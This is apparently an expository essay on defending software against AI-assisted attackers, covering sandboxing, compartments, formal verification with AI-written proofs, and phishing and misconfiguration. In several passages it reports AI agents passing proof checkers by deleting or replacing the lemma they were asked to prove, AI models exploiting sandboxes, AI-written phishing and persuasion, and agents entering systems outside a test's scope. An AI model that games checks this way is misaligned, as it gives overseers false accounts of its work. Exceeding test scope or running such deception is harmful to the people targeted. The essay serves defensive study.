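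A shorter list of permitted system calls doesn't stop an attack that needs only those calls. In Heelan's hardest test, GPT-5.2 wrote a file to disk from inside a sandbox. Writing a file requires the kernel, so the sandbox must have allowed the calls the exploit used. A stricter filter might have stopped the exploit, but it would also have stopped the program from writing files legitimately. A filter that blocks a rarely needed call can also make the program fail unexpectedly.

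### Splitting a program into compartments

A large program usually gives all its parts the same permissions. Compartmentalization divides it into parts with separate permissions, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research efforts and 61 systems in everyday use, and distinguishes three arrangements. A sandbox protects the system from one distrusted part, such as an image-processing library. A safebox protects one valuable part, such as a secret key, from the rest of the system. Mutual distrust protects two parts from each other.

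Developers can draw the boundaries around code or around data. The clinic could put its picture library in one compartment for all patients, which protects the rest of the program from a faulty library. Or it could give each patient a separate copy of the whole upload process, which also protects patients from one another.

In Lee and Brumley's tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the engine's internal sandbox stopped nearly everything the publicly available AI models tried, but it failed against Mythos Preview on almost half of the flaws.

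Compartments take work to build, and they slow the program down because data has to cross their boundaries. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) cites a DARPA research programme that asked for less than 5 percent overhead with compartments as small as single functions. At 5 percent, an owner needs about one extra machine for every twenty. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that compartments are still far from common, and that developers who use them mostly define them by hand. Automatic methods save labour but use less information about what the program is for, so they tend to protect it less well.

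### Disconnecting from networks

Disconnecting a machine from every network removes all remote channels at once. If the clinic kept its archive of old records on a computer with no network connection, an attacker on the internet could not directly exploit flaws in that computer's software.

In Faghani's simulation, weakening the connections between systems reduced risk less than doubling the capacity to fix flaws did. The simulation used synthetic inputs, so this is weak evidence about real networks.

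Staff also have to carry records to a disconnected machine by hand, which takes time and can bring in malicious files. Updates arrive the same way, so the machine probably runs old software with known flaws, which make an attack easier for anyone who does reach it. Most of the clinic's work can't be done on a disconnected machine, because patients send their photographs over the internet.

### A small core surrounded by sandboxes

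Buterin combines several of these measures in one design. He expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges. The programs at the edges run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. They may contain many bugs, and he thinks AI will add many more by producing large amounts of hasty code. The core manages everything else, so its failure would expose the user's data and money. Buterin therefore wants developers to keep the core small, shrink it further where they can, and use AI to help secure it. He suggests the operating system's kernel, or part of it, and Ethereum as examples of such cores.

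In the clinic, the core would store patients' records and decide who may open each one. The upload page, the picture library and the search box would run at the edge. An attacker who took over the picture library with a malicious photograph could spoil that photograph but could not request anyone's records from the core.

Peisert and colleagues had already argued in 2012 that the combination of an untrusted program and a trusted sandbox can be partly trusted. They also thought that critical systems should not run general-purpose operating systems, since the computers on an aircraft carrier don't need to run PowerPoint.

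Everything that enforces the boundaries between compartments is part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all be correct for security to hold. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, this typically includes the processor and the software that controls the compartments, and sometimes the compiler or the whole kernel. This trusted core may therefore be much larger than it looks. A small core is easier to verify formally, but Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around verified components.

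Keeping valuable data out of the edges is also hard. The page where doctors read records has to handle those records, so a flaw there can expose them even if the core works perfectly. The supplier could move that page into the core, but that would make the core larger. Or the core could release one patient's record at a time, each to a fresh copy of the page that can't retrieve another. An attacker who took over one copy would get one record instead of all of them.

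### What several barriers add up to

Suppose an attacker has to get past the upload page's checks, the picture library's sandbox and the core's permission checks, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of getting past each of them. If the three barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). At $10 per attempt, that would cost $10,000. A fourth independent barrier of the same strength would lower the chance of success over 1,000 attempts to about 10 percent, and a fifth would lower it to about 1 percent.

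To make another independent attempt, an attacker needs a new flaw, method or target, rather than the same failed exploit repeated against the same machine. AI agents can find these with little effort.

The estimate of 1,000 attempts also holds only if every attempt starts from outside. An attacker who breaks the first barrier and keeps that position needs about ten attempts per barrier, or about 30 in total. To get the full benefit of three barriers, the clinic has to detect and remove intruders, or restart its compartments from clean copies so often that nobody can keep a position for long.

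The barriers are rarely independent either. Suppose the same kernel enforces all three, and one attempt in 100 uses a kernel flaw that defeats them together. Each barrier still fails one time in ten, but the chance that all three fail at once rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is then almost certain to succeed. Adding more barriers that rely on the same kernel can't reduce an attempt's chance of success below 1 percent.

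Barriers can also fail together because the people who built them think alike. Peisert and colleagues describe studies in which several programmers separately wrote the same program, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. This tended not to work with students, who had learned from the same instructor, but it worked in a company where the programmers had different training. One part of a system can also make another less safe when they interact.

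AI could make this problem worse if the supplier uses one model to write or check all three barriers, because the barriers may then share whatever flaws that model overlooks. In Unit 42's trial, different models found largely separate flaws, which suggests that the supplier should check each barrier with several models.

### Objections and a reply

The most basic objection is that a useful system has to accept input. The clinic can delete its search box but not its upload page. Some programs have little code to remove. The text-editing tool sed follows instructions from a script, and because a script can call on almost any of sed's features, Bilal and colleagues had to keep 92 percent of its code.

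Compartments also expose attack surfaces to each other. For example, an attacker who takes over the sandboxed picture library can make it return a shrunken photograph with a false size. If the main program trusts that size, it may write past the end of its own memory and let the attacker escape the sandbox. An attacker can also trick a more privileged compartment into misusing its permissions, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. Developers have to check what passes between every pair of compartments that communicate, and ten compartments can have up to 45 such pairs.

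Organisations keep adding software, so a clinic that deletes its search box may later buy a booking system. They also have to repeat the trimming for each new version, and Amin Azad and colleagues sometimes had to rewrite their test scripts because a form had changed slightly. Even security products add to the attack surface, and in the most serious known PHP2Shell break-in, the attacker entered through firewalls.

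Even an imperfect reduction lets defenders concentrate their search on less code, but attackers can do the same, so the benefit depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Suppose a supplier cuts the code that matters for security to a tenth of its size, the number of flaws falls in proportion, and both sides spend all their hours on what is left.

If flaws are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, the number an attacker can expect to find depends on how many there were at the start and on the ratio of the attacker's search hours to the defender's. Cutting the initial number of flaws to a tenth doesn't change that ratio, so the attacker can expect to find a tenth as many. If both sides search equally long, an attacker who could expect to find seven flaws before the cut could expect to find 0.7 after it.

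The benefit is far larger if all flaws are equally hard to find. In the case of a million flaws where both sides search 100 times as much as in Anderson's original example, the defender removes 63 percent of the flaws and the attacker can expect to find 37 of the rest. With a tenth of the code and a tenth of the flaws, each hour of searching is ten times as likely to reveal any particular flaw. In the same number of hours, the defender then removes all but about five of the 100,000 flaws, and the attacker can expect to find 0.005.

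Both calculations assume that the deleted or isolated nine-tenths no longer matter. If the booking system the clinic buys in June can read every patient's record, its code matters, even if no one considers it part of the core.

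## Proving software correct, and what a proof leaves out

The small core that guards the clinic's records may itself have flaws, and searching for them cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out whole kinds of flaw for every possible input by proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. The proof does not cover anything the specification omits, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

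### A proof about three lines of code

Suppose the clinic's program keeps a patient's photographs in a list of n items, numbered 0 to n − 1, and an outsider can ask for item number i. A specification might require that:

1. if i is between 0 and n − 1, the program returns item i;
2. for any other i, it returns "none";
3. it never reads memory outside the list.

The implementation is the code that actually runs:

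```
read(list, n, i):
    if i < n, return list[i]
    otherwise, return "none"
```

To prove that the code meets the specification, we split the problem into two cases. When i is n or more, the code returns "none" without reading anything, as it should. When i is less than n, the code reads item i, so we have to show that i is between 0 and n − 1. The check guarantees that i is at most n − 1, but i could still be negative, so the proof fails. The failed step shows us the flaw, which is that an attacker can ask for item −1 and the program will read whatever lies just before the list in memory.

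If we change the check to "if i ≥ 0 and i < n", we can prove both cases. Together they cover every list and every number, whereas a tester who tried each i separately would have to test 2^64 values on most modern computers.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take months of ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be small enough for people to inspect closely. Lean, a programming language for writing both code and proofs, relies on a small checker called its kernel. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in different languages, that can check the same proof. Even very long proofs can be checked this way. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic has announced a 13-million-line Lean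 proof of the theorem.

The corrected program can still leak photographs. Its specification doesn't require that the person asking for item i be the patient in the picture, so a program that shows every patient's photographs to everyone could meet the specification.

### seL4

seL4 is the best-known verified operating-system kernel. It is a microkernel, which means it does little more than divide up memory and processor time and pass messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

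*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The proof rules out memory-safety errors and many other flaws. Later proofs covered integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't read data without permission). These definitions are short enough for people to check by hand.

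*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its proof has 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The verification work took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines of verified code per person per day. The verification work also uncovered more than a hundred defects that testing had missed.

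The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, that the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions are correct, and that no device can overwrite the kernel's memory. Many devices can write to memory directly, and a faulty one could change the kernel's data without running any code on the processor. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

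DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in its HACMS programme, which applied formal methods to military vehicles. In 2015 a team of professional hackers tried to take over Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter whose on-board computer used seL4 to keep its programs apart. The hackers had six weeks and started with control of one part of the computer, but they never reached the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's software was unverified, so the result supports using a small verified core to isolate the programs around it. It is weaker evidence about today's attackers, because the test involved only one human team, working for six weeks without AI.

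### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Language models often write convincing arguments that are wrong. This matters much less for proofs, because the checker rejects any proof with a bad step and the model can try again.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built on this principle. Aria gives a coding agent one lemma, an intermediate statement within a larger proof, and lets the agent prove it in any way it can. If the checker rejects the attempt, the agent receives the error and the part still unproved, and can retry up to 30 times.

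Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It proved 79 percent of them on its first attempt and averaged a little over five minutes per lemma. A difficult lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a project that verifies parts of Rust's standard library.

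However, experts had already done much of the work by choosing the definitions, stating each lemma and ordering the lemmas so that the later ones could be proved. The original proofs were also public, so the model may have seen them in training. But Kan and colleagues found that, apart from trivial cases, the agent's proofs differed from the originals. They also had Aria prove 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, although proofs of the corresponding results existed in another language.

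Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and give no cost per lemma. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) does report costs. Its 849 proof tasks come from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task requires proving one function or lemma correct against a human-written specification. The table shows results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is the cost per task divided by the success rate.

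| Task | Proved | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 tasks, with the experts' lemmas stated | 94% | $13.65 | about $15 |
| 460 tasks with those lemmas removed | 87% | $52 | about $60 |
| The hardest project, with lemmas removed | 41% | $96 | about $234 |

Without the experts' lemmas, the model had to break each proof into manageable parts itself. This made the proofs far more expensive, and in the hardest project the model usually failed. One failed attempt cost more than $500. Memorization probably doesn't explain the high scores, since Opus 4.5 proved 93 percent of the tasks from an operating system whose code was not yet public. In a separate trial on another operating-system project, models completed 33 proofs that the human experts had not finished.

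Other results are lower. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that an agent proved 12 of 60 lemmas about code from the Linux kernel. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model small enough to run locally proved 51.67 percent of the seL4 theorems it was given. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows a theorem from seL4 that language models failed to prove even after several rounds of error messages. These studies used different models, proof tools and selections of theorems, so their results don't establish a trend.

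An agent can also get the checker to accept a file without proving the original lemma, by deleting it or replacing it with a weaker one. Aria's harness therefore checks that every original lemma is still there, unchanged. Buterin reports that a model he used replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with a different one. Someone who receives an AI-written proof can let the checker verify the steps but still has to read the final statement.

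### The cost objection

Until recently, cost was the main reason to leave software unverified. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, an essay updated in 2018, describes Microsoft's Project Ironclad, a complete set of verified software that needed five lines of verification for each line of ordinary code and cost roughly ten times as much as comparable unverified software. The essay predicted that verification would become the more economical choice within a decade.

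Verifying seL4 cost an estimated $350 to $400 per line. At $400 a line, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $16 billion. If the world has 500 billion lines of code, which is a very rough guess, verifying all of it would cost $200 trillion.

The Linux figure is based on cost growing in proportion to size, but verification seems to become more expensive per line as programs grow. In the same estimate, seL4 has 10,500 lines, and Linux is about 3,800 times as large. If cost grew with size to the power of 1.2, verifying Linux would cost about $83 billion. If it grew with the square of size, verifying Linux would cost about $61 trillion. Developers could avoid much of the extra cost by dividing a system into parts that they can verify separately, but nobody designed Linux to be verified that way.

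AI could make proofs drastically cheaper. Suppose Linux has two million functions of 20 lines each. At the table's costs per successful proof, proving them all would cost between $30 million and about $470 million. If developers changed a tenth of the functions each year, new proofs at $60 each would add $12 million a year.

Those prices cover only proofs of functions that already have specifications. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues have no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole project into the right specification for each function while fixing the code. If that work and the necessary redesign made up a fifth of the $16 billion, verifying Linux would still cost $3.2 billion with free proofs. The proof prices are also optimistic, because they come from systems that experts had designed for verification and already shown to be correct, whereas a function in Linux may have a flaw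 that makes it impossible to prove correct.

Few computer owners need a verified Linux. It would probably be more useful to add verified drivers, network software and encryption to seL4, starting with simple connected devices. If this took 500,000 lines, it would cost $200 million at seL4's price per line, before any savings from AI. Cost is therefore a weak objection to verifying a core that millions of machines could share, though it is still a strong objection to verifying everything.

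### Buterin's case for proof

Buterin reached a similar conclusion in his 18 May 2026 essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*. His optimism is based on a long decline in flaws, which he thinks proof can speed up. Proof suits programs whose goal is much easier to state than to achieve.

For example, the rule that the clinic's upload page must never write outside the photograph folder takes one line, however complicated the page's code becomes. Buterin's own example is a type of cryptographic proof that lets one computer show another that it has run a program correctly. The software is very complex, but its main security property is short. If the receiver accepts the proof, either the claimed output is right or somebody has broken the underlying cryptography.

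AI could also write fast code that people can hardly read. Programmers normally accept slower code because colleagues have to understand it. Buterin suggests having AI write one version in low-level machine instructions and another in readable code, then prove that both always give the same result. People would inspect the readable version while computers run the fast one. Developers are already trying this with the software that runs Ethereum's smart contracts.

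He also expects proofs to catch mistakes where two components meet. Each component may be correct on its own but make a false assumption about the other. People find it hard to reason about a whole system at once, but a proof of the whole system has to account for every connection.

Buterin doesn't claim that a proof shows software to be correct in the everyday sense of doing what people intended, because nobody can write down human intentions completely. He sees tests, type systems (automatic checks that code uses each kind of data properly) and proofs as different ways of stating the same intention, so that a computer can look for contradictions between them. If ten people each list properties that a program should have, one may think of something the others missed, whereas ten versions of a program that provably behave alike can all share the same fatal flaw.

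His strongest claim is about the small secure cores in his design, where he thinks the saying that bugs are inevitable will turn out to be false. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes how such work might look. Its narrator sits in a café and merges new proofs from a phone, because passing the automatic checks "usually means correct". Whether that is true depends on what the checks cover.

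### Böhme's argument against guarantees

Marcel Böhme, whose work with Falk measured the growing resources that fuzzing requires, argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He describes nine obstacles to a reliable guarantee of security, and his argument depends mainly on three of them.

People don't know every property that a secure system needs. In 2018 Google added a tool for cropping pictures to Android. Five years later, researchers found that the part cropped out was still in the file, so anyone who had cropped a card number out of a photo might have shared the number anyway. Nobody had thought to require that cropping remove the data.

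When people do know the property, they have to turn it into a rule that a tool can check, and an attacker may violate the property without breaking the rule. For example, a secret key should not affect how long a program takes to run. To enforce this, developers might forbid the program from making certain decisions based on the key, or require that the key not affect how quickly the processor finds data in its fast temporary memory. Each rule blocks some leaks but misses others.

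A proof also describes a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme (2025) argues that attackers can always exploit such gaps.

Nobody can prove a working system safe from every attack. Such a proof would need a complete list of the ways the system could harm its owner, and no method can show that a list is complete. The participant in the thread about Hotz and Yudkowsky who imagined software proven free of every possible class of error would need such a list.

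Even if the argument is right, a system could be flawless without anyone being able to prove it. Böhme's examples show that people often overlook something, so it is sensible to assume that any large system has flaws. The examples are weaker evidence of flaws in a core of a few thousand lines that people have studied for years.

It also leaves narrower guarantees intact. Böhme accepts that a proof establishes the stated properties of a model under the stated assumptions. The corrected photograph program never reads outside its list, as long as the compiler and the processor work correctly.

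The argument also doesn't show that attackers can afford to find the weaknesses that remain. Böhme's 2025 article treats security as the cost of an attack, and gives the example of a phone maker whose successive protections eventually made the next break-in too expensive to be practical. He recommends that defenders use each successful attack to improve their methods as well as the program. After an attack based on timing, they would add timing to the specification and check everything again. But the first attacker to notice that a property is missing can exploit the gap in every system whose specification omits it, including verified ones.

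### How verified systems have failed

*Formal Verification, Casually Explained* lists three assumptions that a proof still depends on: the specification matches what people wanted, the checker catches errors in the proof, and the model includes every real event that affects the program. All three have failed in practice, and so has the simpler assumption that the proof covers all the code.

**A specification can be wrong.** Libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library made by the company Cryspen, implements the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen, describes an error in the specification of a step that expands shortened numbers.

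This step multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. When d is 1, an input of 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 1,664 ÷ 2 = 832.

The code that users ran was right, so a completed proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project's settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. Another file contained the false lemma that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit. Its proof was also unchecked by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that turned on full checking, even though the documentation listed the file as verified. Symbolic Software sells security audits and was in an angry public dispute with Cryspen, but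 anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

**A specification can also be too weak.** General-purpose AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems states that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. A program that never changed the data at all would also satisfy that theorem. The project proved other properties too, but the example shows why somebody has to read the theorem statements.

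Long specifications are hard to read. The tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench average 498 lines of specification, and those in its hardest project have more than 2,000. A reviewer could miss a mistake there as easily as in ordinary code.

**Some code has no proof.** *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the encryption reused numbers it must use only once. This could let an attacker read or forge messages.

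Cryspen replied that its guarantees cover only the verified parts and that it documents which parts those are. It also described HACL*, an older verified library whose code Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the approximately 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code that accompany 135,000 lines generated from verified code. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. Practices varied between the two projects. He recommends running the proofs automatically and stating clearly what they cover.

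**The proof tool can be wrong.** Trail of Bits used an AI model to help find an error in Lean's code for extracting part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the mathematical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean would therefore accept a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

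The false proof relied on an option that trusts the results of compiled code, not on a flaw in the small kernel. Lean lists that option when a user asks for a proof's assumptions. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and fixed the contradiction within five days.

**A proof's assumptions about the layer below can be wrong.** CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 researchers found that it could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field that holds only −32,768 to 32,767. The proof's model of the processor set no limit on that number because CompCert's developers assumed the next tool in the chain would reject anything out of range.

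Those researchers had tested several compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They found no wrong translations in the verified middle part of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time spent on testing.

A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or other physical effects. Suppose a program checks an eight-character access code by comparing one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. If each character can be any of 62 letters and digits, there are about 218 trillion codes. But a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this can find the code one character at a time, in at most 8 × 62 = 496 guesses if the measurements are perfect. A proof that the program accepts only the right code would still hold, because it doesn't cover how long the program takes.

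In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a side channel in the processors of most computers. To save time, these processors predict which instructions come next and start running them. If a prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work leaves small differences in timing that can reveal secret data. Böhme notes that Spectre broke seL4's confidentiality guarantee, which didn't cover timing.

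Careful programming can't fully prevent such leaks, because a compiler may turn code that always takes the same time into code that doesn't. Cryspen gives no guarantee against side channels in compiled libcrux code. According to Buterin, an attacker a few metres away may be able to recover a key by recording faint electrical signals over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have proved some designs safe against such measurements, but each proof assumes limits on what the attacker can measure.

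**Hardware faults.** A correct proof about software does not prevent faults in the hardware that runs it. In 2023 a researcher found that some AMD processors could leak data between programs that were supposed to be isolated, including programs run by different customers on one cloud server. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which it may not have permission to write.

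### A smaller target

Supporters of verification reply that in each of these failures, attackers still had less to attack. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment that supports them, in which an AI agent attacked the Lean version of zlib with fuzzers and other tools. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation to keep the agent from learning that the code was verified and giving up early.

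In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105 million times and found no memory-safety errors in its own code. But they found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. They also found a serious memory-safety error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. When a program tried to allocate an enormous block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the size for its own records. The total was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program write far more.

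Proving part of a program correct, like deleting code, lets attackers and defenders concentrate on what is left, which here is the archive reader and the runtime. Both flaws had ordinary fixes, and developers could extend the proofs to the archive reader.

A smaller target can also be more valuable to attackers. The runtime error affected every version of Lean, so an attacker who found it first could have looked for a way to use it against any program written in the language. A processor flaw affects every machine with that chip, whatever software it runs. As proofs remove flaws from individual programs, attackers have more reason to study the layers that many programs share, and AI makes those layers easier to study. Processors are the hardest of these layers to repair, because a software update can't replace a chip.

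## Ways in that need no software flaw

Even if the clinic's supplier removed every flaw from its program and from every layer beneath it, an attacker with a doctor's password could still log in and read patients' records. The program would be working correctly, because its specification requires it to show records to anyone who logs in as the doctor. An attacker could also fool the receptionist, find a backup that the clinic left open to the internet, tamper with the supplier's next update, or bribe an employee.

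### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, which it defines as incidents where data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. The first four rows of the table show how breaches began, excluding those caused by staff errors or insider misuse. The last three rows are shares of all breaches, and the third-party row overlaps with the others.

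| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | not listed | 6% |
| Third party involved | 30% | 48% |
| Staff errors | 12% | 8% |
| Insider misuse | 7% | 3% |

Phishing means sending a deceptive message that asks the reader to do something, such as enter a password on a fake website. Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, such as a phone call from someone pretending to be the help desk. Phishing, pretexting and stolen credentials, which are mostly passwords, together started 35 percent of these breaches, slightly more than exploited flaws did.

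Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in counting. Verizon listed pretexting separately for the first time, and many pretexting cases also involve a stolen password. Under the old method, the share would have been 16 percent. The table also records only the first known step of each breach, but attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches.

Third-party involvement has more than tripled to 48 percent of breaches. It was 15 percent two reports ago, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). But Verizon's count includes breaches in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's product. If nearly all the exploited flaws were in such products, those breaches would make up more than half of the 48 percent.

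Verizon also began collecting more data in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns. This adds outside attacks but hardly any staff errors to the total, so the falling share of errors doesn't show that staff make fewer mistakes.

### Deceiving staff

AI can write a separate phishing message for each target, which used to take a person's time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which 101 people each received one of four kinds of email. An AI tool that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got 54 percent to click a link, the same as human experts. AI with some human help got 56 percent, and arbitrary phishing emails got 12 percent.

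The human experts did as well as the AI, so the gap between 12 and 54 percent mostly shows that personal messages work better than generic ones. With roughly 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the experts and the AI. In a larger study of 9,000 people at a university, cited in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written emails sent from within the university were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

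*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate phishing emails instead of testing whether they clicked. They rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for existing phishing emails. They also found the AI-written emails less suspicious, particularly when the message seemed personal or the sender credible.

These results have not yet shown up clearly in breach figures. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the break-in methods they had sought AI help with, 44 percent were phishing and 32 percent were exploiting software flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI gives unskilled attackers basic competence in the target's language, which may not be enough to fool more people.

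Attackers don't need to fool many people. When companies test their staff with harmless phishing emails, a median of 1.4 percent click. If each of 50 employees has that chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. In Verizon's data, tests by phone and text message have a median nearer 2 percent, but that figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

AI may add most in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight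 hours and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds.

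In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. This result is closer to what an attacker wants, because people took an action that cost them money.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether AI could talk people into breaking a rule at work. The participants were paid volunteers, and people agree much more easily to give to a children's charity than to reset a stranger's password. The AI would also lose much of its advantage in speed and length on a phone call. But an AI that only matches a champion debater would still be useful to an attacker who could run a thousand copies of it.

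The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That limits AI's use for political campaigning more than for fraud, because a fraud victim only has to believe the story until the password is reset. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

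### Logins that survive a deceived user

Since some staff will always be fooled, the clinic needs a login that protects the account anyway. Passkeys and hardware security keys do this. The doctor's device holds a secret key, and the clinic's service holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. A login then works as follows:

1. The service sends a random number.
2. The browser tells the device which web address is asking.
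3. The device signs the number together with the address, but only if it has a key registered for that address.
4. The service checks the signature.

A fake website has a different address, so the device won't give it a usable signature, even if the page fools the doctor. A code sent by text message lacks this protection, because the doctor can type it into the fake website and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

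Passwords also leak without such deception, often through malware that collects the ones saved on a computer. Verizon found that 73 percent of ransomware victims had credentials leak within a year, half of them in the 95 days before the attack became public. This is weak evidence that the leaks caused the attacks, since even small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days. Passkeys would make leaked passwords useless, but malware on the doctor's computer could still take over a session after the doctor had logged in.

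Attackers can also bypass the login by persuading the help desk to register a new device in the doctor's name, or by persuading the doctor to do the damage directly. Verizon describes a common version in which the attacker floods an employee's inbox with spam, then poses as the help desk and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares their screen. Verizon considers this very hard to detect, because no malicious program runs and the organisation has approved the tools involved.

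A fixed procedure helps more here than teaching staff to recognise liars. If the clinic's rule is to hang up and ring the help desk on its usual number, the employee doesn't have to judge how convincing the caller is.

### Misconfiguration and safe defaults

Some attackers don't need a password or to talk to anyone, because the owner has left something open. The clinic's technician might copy the patients' photographs to online storage and set it to public by mistake. A wrong setting still counts as a vulnerability, but the supplier can't remove it by correcting the code, because the storage is working as the technician configured it.

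Misconfiguration is one of the most common errors in Verizon's data. Security researchers report most of the exposed data stores, but nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first. Owners are also slow to correct their settings. In suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months, compared with a median of 43 days for patching a known exploited flaw.

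An AI agent could cheaply check the settings of many organisations, but there is little measured evidence of how much this helps attackers. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Defenders can also use agents to check their own settings, and they have an advantage because they can read the configuration directly, while an outsider has to infer it.

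The best structural defence is a safe default, because one decision by a supplier can protect every new customer. If online storage stays private until someone chooses to make it public, and a new device won't start until its owner sets a password, a clinic without a technician gets the same protection from these defaults as a bank.

Safe defaults work best where nearly everyone needs the same setting, such as a second login check for administrators. Even so, 37 percent of organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had an administrator account on a cloud infrastructure service without this check. The figure was 14 percent for Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a wave of break-ins. Permissions are harder to set by default because they differ between organisations. Only a clinic, for example, knows which of its staff need which records.

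### Tampering with suppliers

The best-known recent attempt to spread a malicious update involved XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project, which had a single overstretched maintainer. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases.

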